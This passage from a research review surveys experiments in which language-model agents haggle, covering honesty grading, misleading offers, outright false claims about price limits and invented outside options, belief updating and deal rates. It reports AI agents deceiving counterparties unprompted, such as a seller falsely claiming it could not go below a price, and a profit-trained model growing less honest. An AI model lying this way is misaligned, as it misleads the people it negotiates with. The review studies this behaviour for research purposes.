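Honesty is harder to score, because an agent can mislead without saying anything false. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation and grade the agents' honesty from 0 to 4. The grader knew both reservation prices but did not see the agents' private reasoning. A seller with a cost of 40 would get 0 for claiming that it could not go below 55, 1 for a misleading but technically true claim, 2 for keeping its cost to itself, 3 for being open about its cost while still bargaining for more, and 4 for helping the buyer against its own interest. A similar scale measured credulity,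 or how readily an agent trusted claims it could not check.

When the researchers had a model from another company grade the same conversations, it ranked their sixteen experiments for honesty in almost the same order. But in a pilot with one human rater and 20 conversations, GPT-5.2 gave the same grade as the human only 27% of the time, and it was usually more lenient. The pilot deliberately included many conversations on which the models had disagreed, so agreement is probably better in ordinary cases. Even so, the grades are more reliable for comparing large groups of negotiations than for judging a single one.

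### The first experiments

These designs developed partly from four studies published in 2023 and 2024. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the studies now matter mainly for their methods.

Fu and colleagues did not give their agents reservation prices. Building on 2017 work by Lewis and colleagues with much smaller networks, they told one agent to sell a balloon for as much as possible and the other to buy it for as little as possible, and scripted an opening price of $20 and an opening bid of $10. After each negotiation, another model advised one of the agents on how to improve. Claude 1.3's average price as a seller rose from $15.40 to $16.98 after one round of advice, but over several rounds the sellers closed fewer deals. In one conversation, a seller objected that $15 did not even cover its costs. The researchers had not given it any costs, so they could not tell whether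 this was a lie. Later researchers could check such claims because they had assigned the numbers.

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, gave each agent a secret table of payoffs for issues such as the rent in a lease. Before each message, the agent wrote a private note listing the offers it would accept, and the researchers compared this note with the offers it then made. Agreement was rare, even though both sides got nothing without it. When GPT-4 played against itself, the two agents' notes matched in only 28% of negotiations, and in 19% both agents also used the set phrase confirming a deal. For Claude 2, the figures were 61% and 26%, so it often failed because the agents didn't complete the closing procedure. A formal "accept" command, as in the later designs, avoids much of this confusion.

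In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) gave the seller a cost of 40 and the buyer a value of 60, hid each number from the other side, and kept reasoning, messages and proposed trades separate. Prices usually ended below the midpoint of 50, so buyers did better than sellers. In further tests with GPT-4, higher opening prices went with higher final prices (a correlation of 0.72), and the agents tended to split the difference between the last two offers. When the researchers reversed the numbers, so that no price could profit both sides, buyers typically paid more than the item was worth to them.

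Bianchi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could improve its payoff by 20% against an ordinary copy of itself by pretending to be desperate. But the researchers had told it to pretend, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4 would have behaved with only the incentive to misrepresent itself.

Deng and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, hid each agent's limit from the other, and gave neither agent a prior. In early trials, agents sometimes treated their limit as a target, so the final prompt repeatedly stated that the limit was absolute. The agents traded in about 92% of the cases where a profitable deal existed and about 5% of those where none did. Prices averaged within 8.7% of the surplus from the midpoint between the two limits. The agents collected 92.7% of the possible surplus, more than the theoretical maximum of 84% for limits spread evenly over the same range. The comparison is loose,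 because these agents did not know the range and may not have been fully rational.

Some deals still failed. In one conversation, a seller whose cost was $1,000 refused $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer, whose value was $1,100, walked away.

Deng and colleagues also tested how hiding the buyer's valuation affected the price, using agents they had told to be impatient. When both agents knew both valuations, the seller, who moved first, got a price above the midpoint by 28% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew both, the price fell to about the midpoint, so secrecy helped the buyer, as theory predicts.

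In some earlier experiments, agents could send only a few fixed messages, such as an offer, an acceptance or a rejection. They could exaggerate through their prices but could not lie in words. Later researchers brought back free-form messages alongside the formal offers, which let them compare the limit an agent claimed with the one in its prompt.

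## Do the agents misrepresent what they know, and does it pay?

An agent can hide its limit by withholding it, making a misleading offer or stating something false. Withholding alone is not misrepresentation, since it tells the other side nothing false, and most people expect it when haggling. A study that counts all three as one behavior can make ordinary withholding look like lying.

### What the agents told each other

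Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran the fullest experiment on this question. Copies of the same model haggled for up to six rounds over ten cheap goods, such as rice, bananas and soap. The agents had no instruction to lie. The experiment had four conditions: both agents knew both price limits, neither knew the other's, only the seller knew both, or only the buyer knew both. In the last two, the less informed agent knew its own limit and the range of possible limits on the other side. Each of five models negotiated 80 times under each condition.

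When one agent knows both limits and the other knows only its own, the first is called the informed agent. GPT-5.2 graded its honesty on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier, where 2 means that an agent withheld its limit without misleading anyone. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, whichever model they ran on and whether they were buying or selling. GPT-5.2 rated most of their claims as misleading and few as flatly false. When neither agent knew the other's limit, sellers scored between 0.96 and 1.35 and buyers between 1.45 and 1.81.

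Some claims were false. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 had a minimum price of $1.32, and the buyer could pay up to $2.64. The seller opened at $3.20 and noted in its private reasoning that it was starting high as an anchor. In the fourth round it told the buyer, "I can't go below $2.30", 98 cents above its true minimum. The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the surplus.

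How often the agents lied outright depends on which model grades them. In a negotiation over salt, a seller running on GPT-5.2 said that 95 cents was the lowest price that would cover its cost, when its limit was 88 cents. GPT-5.2 graded the seller as misleading, not as lying outright, although the claim was false. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had two models from other companies, Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2, grade a sample of 640 negotiations. GPT-5.2 gave the lowest score, for an outright lie, to about 3% of sellers, GLM 5.2 to 13% and Fable 5 to 25%. GPT-5.2 also scored sellers running on GPT-5.2 about 0.3 points higher than Fable 5 did, and scored those running on two of the other models lower than Fable 5 did.

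In a small pilot, a human rater's grades matched Fable 5's 56% of the time, about twice as often as they matched GPT-5.2's. The human graded more strictly on average than any of the three models, so the published scores may understate the lying.

The main finding doesn't depend on GPT-5.2's grades. GLM 5.2 graded every negotiation, and its average scores for informed agents ranged from 0.9 to 1.7, all below the score for simple withholding. Both graders rated Opus 4.7 the least honest of the five models.

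The evidence on credulity is weaker. On the credulity scale, 2 means that an agent weighed unverifiable claims critically, and 3 means that it tended to trust them. GPT-5.2 rated the uninformed agents between 2.2 and 2.7, or mildly trusting, but GLM 5.2 rated the uninformed buyers played by three of the models just below 2.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, looked for another kind of false statement, the invented outside option, as when a buyer with no other leads claims to have a rival house to fall back on. They had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house, with a limit of $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer, and compared them with people who had negotiated the same sale. GPT-4.1 labeled the tactics in each turn and found invented options 7% of the time for o4-mini, 5% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3% for the human negotiators. The differences are small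 and the labels are noisy, so this is poor evidence that the models lied more than people. The models invented more alternatives when the researchers left out the description of the house and the prices of similar homes, perhaps because they had fewer true things to argue with.

The same agents were often bad at withholding information. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their limit early, although their instructions told them not to. With two models, the median sale price was $225,000, which was the seller's secret limit and so left the seller with no gain, while the human negotiators settled at $230,000. The prompts may explain part of this gap, because the ones Shah and colleagues published gave the buyer a "target price" of $225,000.

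In the business-school scenarios of Zhu and colleagues, a model judge put the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 11% for Grok 4, which still got competitive results. Models of similar ability can therefore differ widely in how often they lie. This is hard to explain by incentives alone, since all the models faced the same ones.

### Why the informed agents did worse

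In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed agents got the smaller share of the surplus, even though a secret should usually help the party that has it and these agents also knew the other side's limit. The table gives the seller's advantage, which is the seller's share minus the buyer's. A value of −0.41 means that the buyer took about 70% of the surplus and the seller about 29%, with the rest lost to a few failed deals.

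| Model | Seller's advantage when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's advantage when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.41 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.41 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.17 | +0.30 |

The agents closed at least 97.5% of deals in every condition, so the informed side lost out because of the prices it agreed to, not because talks broke down. This result is calculated directly from the prices and doesn't depend on a judge.

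Miceli-Barone and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' offers. If the seller's limit for a bag of rice is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, an even split would be $2.10. With these limits, the average behavior of the five models gives roughly the following prices.

| | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening bid | $1.76 | $1.39 |
| Seller's opening price | $2.44 | $2.39 |
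| Buyer's last bid | $2.08 | $1.97 |
| Seller's last price | $2.06 | $1.94 |
| Sale price | $2.07 | $1.96 |

A buyer that knows the seller's limit opens just above it, while a buyer that knows only the range of possible limits, here $1.20 to $2.10, typically bids near the bottom of that range. In this example, the bid is 26 cents below the lowest price the seller could accept. Across the experiment, 66% of uninformed buyers and 71% of uninformed sellers opened beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5 to 7% of agents that knew it. The uninformed agents then conceded more than they would have with full information, but they had started so far away that they still finished ahead.

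The informed seller could have held out, because it knew that the buyer was willing to pay $2.55 and that the low bid reflected ignorance of the seller's limit. Instead it opened slightly lower than it would have against a fully informed buyer, and then conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an agent aware that a good deal exists may prefer to accept it rather than push for the larger share. They also compare the uninformed agent's position to a commitment, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness in bargaining can be a strength.

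Theory allows this outcome. When two parties who know both limits name prices at the same time, any price between the limits can be an equilibrium, since neither gains by moving away from a price the other is sure to name. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from standard models of one-sided secrecy, and of what Deng and colleagues found with agents that took turns making offers. It may also be less general than it looks. Each language model played only against itself, so one that gives way when informed always met an opponent with the same habits. An older and smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the effect.

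Miceli-Barone and colleagues reran the GPT-5.2 negotiations with offers only, to test whether the misleading messages had limited the informed side's losses. When only the seller knew both limits, the average price was below the midpoint by 18% of the surplus with messages and by 10% without them, so the informed seller did better without messages. When only the buyer knew both limits, removing the messages made no clear difference. The uninformed side still came out ahead in both cases, so most of its advantage came from the offers.

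This is evidence that talking did not help the informed agents, but it isn't a clean test of whether lying helped them. The rerun stopped both sides from talking, and the uninformed buyer's arguments may have been more effective than the seller's. A better test would let both sides talk and stop only one from lying.

Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that lying helps an agent get a better deal. When different models negotiated with each other, the one that lied more tended to get more of the surplus. The relationship was statistically clear but small. They estimate that an agent that always lied would get about 3 percentage points more against an agent that never lied than it would if both lied equally often. This is only a correlation, and a model that lies more may also bargain harder in other ways.

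### Does misreporting rise with the incentive?

An agent that lies in a negotiation may be responding to the incentive or repeating the sort of thing sellers say in its training data. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the incentive and keep everything else the same.

The rice example contains a rough test of this kind. The seller knows both limits in each column, and only the buyer's knowledge of the seller's limit changes. A high opening price can mislead the buyer only if the buyer doesn't know that limit. A seller using its opening price to hide its limit should therefore have opened higher in the second column, but it opened slightly lower. Informed buyers were also slightly less aggressive when the seller didn't know their limit. So misleading offers did not increase with the opportunity to mislead. False statements can't be compared this way because Miceli-Barone and colleagues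 did not grade the conversations in which both agents knew everything.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test for statements. It uses the Crawford and Sobel model described earlier, in which Sally wanted a firm to think her slightly more able than she was. A language model plays the adviser, who sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a short message to a listener. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the adviser wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, b, which the prompt states. The researchers set b at 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 and collected 39,569 messages from eight models. They fixed the design for four of the models in advance and added four newer reasoning models later.

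The models overstated the true number by almost exactly the divergence, b. When b was 0, they reported the true number. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01. When b was 0.12 and the true number was 0.50, a model would typically report 0.62. These results pool three wordings of the prompt, one of which told the model that accurate and honest communication was important.

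This misreporting differs from what theory predicts because the messages still revealed most of what the models knew. If b is 0.12, a rational adviser can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.26. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing about the number) to 1 (it reveals the number completely), the models' messages averaged 0.82 when b was 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. The scores fell as b rose, but much more slowly than theory predicts.

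The models' exaggeration also gained them nothing. The listener was a statistical procedure that learned how the messages related to the true numbers, so it could subtract a constant exaggeration. A listener who took 0.62 at face value would have done exactly what the adviser wanted. Against the listener in the experiment, vagueness would have been even worse for the adviser than exaggeration, so the models had no reason to withhold information. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that their results therefore leave open what the same models would do where vagueness would help the adviser.

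Some models could be strategically vague when the researchers told them how many ranges to divide the numbers into. The four reasoning models then named a correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have worked out the ranges or remembered the formula from their training data, but none of them used the ranges without the hint.

The exaggerated reports may not have been lies. Most of the messages were bare numbers, and the prompt did not say whether the number should describe the true state or recommend an action. A model that sends "0.62" may be honestly recommending an action to the listener. The experiment shows that models adjust their messages very precisely to a stated difference in interests, but it doesn't establish that they intend the listener to believe something false.

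Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoided this ambiguity by having 18 older models choose between A and B and tell an opponent which they had chosen. A model that picked A and announced B had clearly made a false statement, though about its own action rather than a reservation price. In the main version, the players had opposed interests, so a model could gain by fooling its opponent. In a comparison version, every outcome was worth zero. Eleven of the 18 models made more false announcements in the main version, but the effect of the payoffs remained statistically significant in only four after correction for multiple comparisons.

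Taylor and Bergen also changed the timing while keeping the payoffs the same. In one version the opponent chose after reading the message, and in the other it had already chosen, so a lie could achieve nothing. Again, 11 models lied more when the lie could make a difference. This is probably the best evidence that models respond to the incentive, because a model that was only imitating a competitive player would have no obvious reason to lie less once the opponent had moved. Even the most deceptive models made false announcements only about half the time. That is the best rate for a liar, since an opponent could predict a player that always lied as easily as one that never did. Taylor and Bergen cautioned, however, that they would need much stronger evidence to conclude that the models had worked this out.

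The bargaining data are consistent with opposed interests making models lie more. In Zhu and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lie rate of 23% when the parties could trade concessions on several issues and 50% when they bargained only over price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that claims are also harder to check in a price negotiation, so the opposed interests may not be the whole explanation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model to maximize its profit, and it became less honest.

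### Is this just haggling?

A natural reply is that the agents were only doing what everybody does in a market. People who haggle keep their limits to themselves, open high and say they can't go any lower, and their opponents expect it.

The reply is largely right about opening offers. Even when both agents knew both limits, they opened by asking for 88% of the surplus on average, and an offer can't mislead an opponent about a limit it already knows. The most extreme openings came from uninformed agents, whose own limit the other side knew. They were probing for a good price, as a sensible person in their position would. Counting high openings as deception would greatly exaggerate how deceptive these agents are. Withholding information is also acceptable, and the honesty scale already treats it as neutral.

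The reply is weaker for false statements. A buyer may know to discount "I can't go below $2.30", but a made-up cost or rival offer is harder to discount because it is specific and could well be true. It is unclear whether models invent such claims more than people do. Shah and colleagues found only a slight difference in invented outside options, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues had no human bargainers for comparison.

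Even when bluffing is normal, it can also do harm in Fearon's theory, because it leads others to discount true statements. Russia's warning in 1914 was true but had little effect, because Berlin expected bluster. Something similar can happen between agents. In one negotiation over bananas, the buyer had just bid $1.40 when the seller, running on GPT-5.2, truthfully said that its minimum was $1.20. The buyer could have held firm or gone lower, but it raised its bid to $1.55 in the next round, and the seller accepted.

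## Do the agents work out what the other side is hiding, and use it?

A bluff matters only if it changes what the listener does. In theory, the listener considers why the speaker might have sent the message, revises its belief about what the speaker is hiding, and bases its next offer on that belief. An agent can fail by misjudging what the speaker is hiding, or by judging it correctly but not acting on it.

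### How a high price should change a belief

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a lamp and thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be $30 or $60. The seller opens at $90. The buyer expects 80% of high-cost sellers to open that high, and 40% of low-cost sellers to bluff by doing the same.

Of every 100 sellers, 50 have the high cost, and 40 of these open at $90. The other 50 have the low cost, and 20 of these open at $90. So 40 of the 60 sellers who open at $90 have the high cost, and the buyer should raise that probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

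P(high cost, given $90) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

The probability of a low cost falls to 1/3. Suppose the buyer can make one final offer. Either type of seller would accept $60, which leaves the buyer with a gain of $20. Only a low-cost seller would accept $30, which leaves a gain of $50. Before the seller spoke, offering $30 was worth $25 on average and was the better choice. Now it is worth only about $17, so the buyer should offer $60.

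A low-cost seller therefore gets $30 more by opening at $90. But if low-cost sellers opened that high as often as high-cost ones, the buyer would learn nothing from the price, as with the claim to be tough in the war example, and would go back to offering $30. A buyer who ignored the low-cost seller's motive for opening high might take $90 as proof of a high cost and overpay every time.

### Early models were easy to talk round

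Psychologists call this sort of attention to a speaker's motives vigilance, and people have a good deal of it. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found a scientific result less credible after learning that it was privately funded, and other work in which a Bayesian model best described how people weigh advice. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) argues that several known faults of language models, including their tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, can be seen as a lack of vigilance.

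*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) describes 41 negotiations from 2023 in which visitors to a public event haggled with GPT-3.5 over a used car. The model opened at $45,000, made small concessions and mostly gave sensible reasons for them. Yet some visitors talked it into whatever price they liked, for instance by feeding it misleading context. The prompt had asked for a fair price but gave the model no minimum to hold to.

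Newer models are much harder to push past a stated limit. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models with TERMS-Bench, the programmed opponent mentioned earlier. In 600 negotiations per model where no profitable deal existed, twelve models never agreed to a deal and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed once. But a model that refuses to lose money can still be talked out of most of its gain, and the credulity scores in the previous section suggest that recent models remain mildly trusting.

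### Scoring the belief apart from the deal

TERMS-Bench can show where an agent goes wrong because the researchers programmed the opponent and know its private information. Before each negotiation, the program draws the opponent's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). These settings and the agent's recent offers control how readily the opponent accepts and how fast it concedes. GPT-5.2 puts the opponent's moves into words but does not influence its prices.

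In every round, the agent sees a price and a message. It replies with its own move and message and reports its current estimate of all three hidden settings. Zhang and colleagues averaged the errors in these estimates into a single belief error, where zero is perfect. They scored the agent's share of the surplus separately, counting a failed negotiation as zero. Some of the results were:

| Model | Belief error | Share of surplus where a deal existed |
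|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.247 | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 64% |

Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its opponent of the 13 models but ranked ninth in surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and ranked fifth. GPT-4o-mini's beliefs were slightly more accurate than Gemini's, but it earned less than a third as much surplus. It also did worse than a simple program that conceded 30% of its remaining room with each offer.

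For every leading model, the error in its beliefs about its opponent stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, mostly because it guessed the opponent's stance poorly. An agent that updates properly should become more accurate as offers accumulate.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated a reference strategy, roughly the best anyone could do against this opponent, and measured how far each agent fell short of it. Next they gave the agents the exact Bayesian probabilities in each round, so the agents no longer had to work out anything about the opponent. The agents seem to have made little use of this information. It closed 18% of the gap for both Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with it than without it.

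Telling the agents the opponent's actual settings had a much larger effect on some of them. It closed a further 82% of the gap for Grok 4.20 and took Claude Opus 4.7 past the reference strategy, which is only an approximation. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained. The stronger models could apparently use a known fact but made poor use of a probability, while the weakest could use neither. This is tentative, because in another of the paper's tests leading models closed only a limited part of the gap even when the researchers revealed hidden information.

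It also seems inconsistent with the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, in which informed sellers running on Claude Opus 4.7 got the smaller share. Different opponents may explain this. The programmed opponent tends to keep moving toward its own limit, so an agent that knows the limit can wait, whereas the buyers facing the Claude sellers opened with very low bids.

A bargainer who acts on probabilities also has to accept that some offers will be refused, as the lamp buyer would when offering $30. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected, but they still collected the most surplus. The language models bargained more conservatively and collected about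 as much as the people did.

### When the opponent's words make things worse

Some versions of the TERMS-Bench opponent send messages that reflect their stance, and others send messages that give little away. All 13 models did worse against the more revealing opponents. The loss ranged from about 1 percentage point of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6 for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it was statistically clear for nine of the models. The extra information should never hurt a rational agent, since the agent can ignore the messages and the opponent's prices do not depend on their wording.

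Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that friendly messages drew the agents into conceding too much, while pressure made their play brittle. The loss shrank when the agents bargained over real products and could see a reference price, perhaps because this gave them better information than the opponent's tone.

The opponent follows a fixed program, so it can't adapt its story to what the agent seems to believe, as a bluffing agent could. The test therefore measures how well agents interpret offers and tone, and is weaker evidence of whether they would detect a determined liar.

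### Knowing the other side's priorities

A sale with many terms gives an agent more ways to use what it knows. If a buyer cares a lot about the warranty and the seller doesn't, the seller can offer the warranty in return for a higher price, and both may gain. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make such trades.

Their agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. The researchers gave each agent its own random priorities and kept them private by default. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The hidden information was therefore each side's priorities, whereas most of the experiments so far hid a reservation price.

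The informed agents had instructions in their prompt to treat the other side's most important items as leverage, give nothing away for free, and offer just enough for the other side to accept. They therefore didn't have to work out for themselves how to use the list.

Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B. Each condition had 100 negotiations. In the table, a score of 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal. The scores cover completed deals only.

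| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's gain was well outside the margin of error, but the seller's loss was small enough to be chance. If failed negotiations count as zero, the seller's average falls further, from about 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's gain disappears. A buyer who had the list gained almost nothing from it.

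The agents had noticed the information they were given about the other side. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read each agent's private reasoning and extract what it believed the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five strongest preferences and got the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' accuracy was above 70%. Before anyone had made an offer, one buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual service. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt listed the seller's preferences. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they were learning something from the conversation.

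To find out where the advantage went, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They measured how far the new offer moved toward what the agent believed the other side wanted. They also measured the agent's own gain, which is the average movement in its favor on its top priorities. Suppose a seller's top priorities are a high price and a late delivery, both on scales from 0 to 1. If it cuts the price by 0.2 and pushes delivery back by 0.3, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2, or 0.05. If it makes the same price cut but leaves delivery unchanged, its own gain is −0.1.

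The gain on turns when agents conceded something was typically near zero or negative, whereas it would usually be positive if they were trading well. It tended to be lowest for whichever side had the extra information. Sellers used their knowledge of the buyer mainly to give the buyer what it wanted. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer's choice prevailed in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or the interior did not get a better price in return.

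This measure would miss a trade spread over two turns, in which an agent concedes first and gets something in return later. But the final deals don't suggest that sellers got something in return later. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Shah and colleagues similarly found in their house sale that people adapted to what they inferred about the opponent, while the models kept to fixed points whatever their bargaining power.

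Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write a plan before each offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. The deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Each plan was sensible on its own, but the two sides' plans worked against each other. In one exchange, the buyer offered to adjust the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller responded by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000.

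The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The buyer's gain when only the seller had the list was almost identical, at 0.070. DeepSeek-R1 buyers were more accommodating than Qwen buyers, so the buyers' firmness seems to depend on the model.

The sellers may have been soft partly because the prompt told every agent that making a deal was important and that any deal above its walk-away point was better than none. Both models also date from 2025. The best current models might make better use of such a list, given how well some newer models used the facts they learned in TERMS-Bench.

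### Which instructions helped

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) showed that instructions can change how an agent treats the other side. In the competition it describes, participants from dozens of countries wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the prompts.

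GPT-4.5 scored the prompts for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Warm agents reached deals more often, and in the rental and job negotiations they earned more points overall. When they reached a deal, though, warm agents got less from it, while dominant agents got more. The benefit of warmth came from keeping the other side from walking away. These are correlations, since participants wrote their own prompts and warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways.

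MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents with different prompts. The first was prompted to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and other agents often walked away from it. The second was prompted to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it had learned by listening to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, cautioned in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to put up with bad treatment.

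Some agents tried to extract their opponents' private information directly, but the prompt that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations relied on preparation. Before making an offer, the agent had to set its walk-away point, assess what the other side was likely to want and know, and compare several strategies. This looks more successful than the trade plans that Cosentino and colleagues imposed, but the competition results can't separate the benefit of thinking about the opponent from that of the other preparation. GPT-4o-mini was also the weakest bargainer in TERMS-Bench, and a model that already prepares unprompted might gain much less from the same instructions.

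## Do negotiations break down or drag on when a deal exists?

Bargainers who exaggerate their limits, or misjudge the other side's, can miss a profitable deal, reach it late, or accept one that loses them money. In two large experiments from 2026, language-model agents rarely deadlocked but often took longer than theory predicts. The weaker models tended to agree too readily, sometimes to deals they should have refused.

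### Aggressive openings and few deadlocks

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each negotiation could last up to ten rounds, with no penalty for delay. When a profitable deal existed, each model's average deal rate was between 86% and 98%.

| Model | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller | Opening price as a multiple of cost | Margin given up per round as seller | Share of surplus as seller |
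|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 | 55% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 2.07 | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 2.14 | 54% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 92.1% | 1.97 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 2.06 | 43% | 73% |

The table shows how much of its margin the seller gives up each round in negotiations that end in a deal. The margin is the gap between the seller's current price and its cost.

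o3 exaggerated the most, yet it closed the most deals in both roles and took the largest share of the surplus, so exaggeration alone does not explain deadlock. With a cost of $80, o3 typically opened at about $243, while the other models opened between $158 and $171. It still closed deals because it backed down quickly. If the markup over cost shrinks by 55% per round, an opening price of $243 falls to about $153 and then to $113. When o3 negotiated with itself, it closed 99.3% of profitable deals.

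Gemini 2.5 Pro opened much lower as a seller, but it conceded more slowly than any other model and had the lowest deal rate in that role. In the example at the start of the report, the buyer and seller deadlocked because neither changed its story, whereas a bluff does much less harm if the seller soon abandons it.

Conceding quickly doesn't guarantee a deal either. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining margin each round, more than any other model, but it closed the fewest deals and got only 24% of the surplus in those it closed. Its negotiations were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average, and Bergemann and colleagues associate its low deal rate with walking away more often. Its 83% deal rate against the slow-conceding Gemini 2.5 Pro was the lowest of all 25 pairings.

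These correlations come from only five models, all given the same advice to open aggressively. Deadlock can also become common after training, as it did when the researchers taught smaller models to imitate more selective bargainers.

### Is a 90% deal rate high or low?

Across all 25 pairings, the agents closed about 94% of the profitable deals. To judge this figure, we need to know how many deals rational bargainers would close, which depends on how the researchers drew the limits.

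Bergemann and colleagues based each item's limits on its past prices. About 60% of their catalog came from secondhand listings, for which they set the lowest past price at half the highest. If those prices are $100 and $200, the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $90, and the buyer's value anywhere from $40 to $210. These ranges overlap, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

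The theorem lets us calculate the highest possible deal rate. When limits are spread evenly over their ranges, the average surplus of completed deals must be at least half the largest possible surplus. In the earlier example, where both limits were between $0 and $1.00, that minimum was 50 cents. Here the largest possible surplus is $210 minus $60, or $150, so the minimum is $75.

The average surplus over all profitable pairs is only about $68, so rational bargainers have to lose some of the deals with the smallest surplus. At a minimum, they lose those with a surplus below about $14, which make up 11% of all profitable deals. The highest possible deal rate is therefore about 89%.

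A single take-it-or-leave-it offer from the buyer comes close to this limit. If the buyer chooses the price that is best for itself, the two sides close about 89% of profitable deals. If the seller makes the offer instead, they close only 50%, because the seller doesn't know how much the buyer can pay and does best by setting a price that many buyers will refuse.

The highest possible deal rate is lower when an item's past prices are closer together. A hair dryer in the catalog had sold for between $365 and $430, and for its range of limits the highest possible rate is about 72%.

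The agents' 90% deal rate is higher than fully rational, self-interested bargainers could have achieved, probably because the agents conceded where such bargainers would have held out. The comparison is loose because the theorem assumes that both sides know the ranges the limits are drawn from, and these agents saw only the item's past prices.

Agents can reach more deals than theory predicts and still lose more of the surplus. Rational bargainers would lose 11% of deals, but those deals have so little surplus that together they account for only about 1% of the total. If the agents lost 6% of deals at random, they would lose about 6% of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues sorted their results by the buyer's value and the seller's cost, not by the surplus at stake, so their figures don't show whether the failures were mostly deals with little surplus.

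### People in real markets lose more deals

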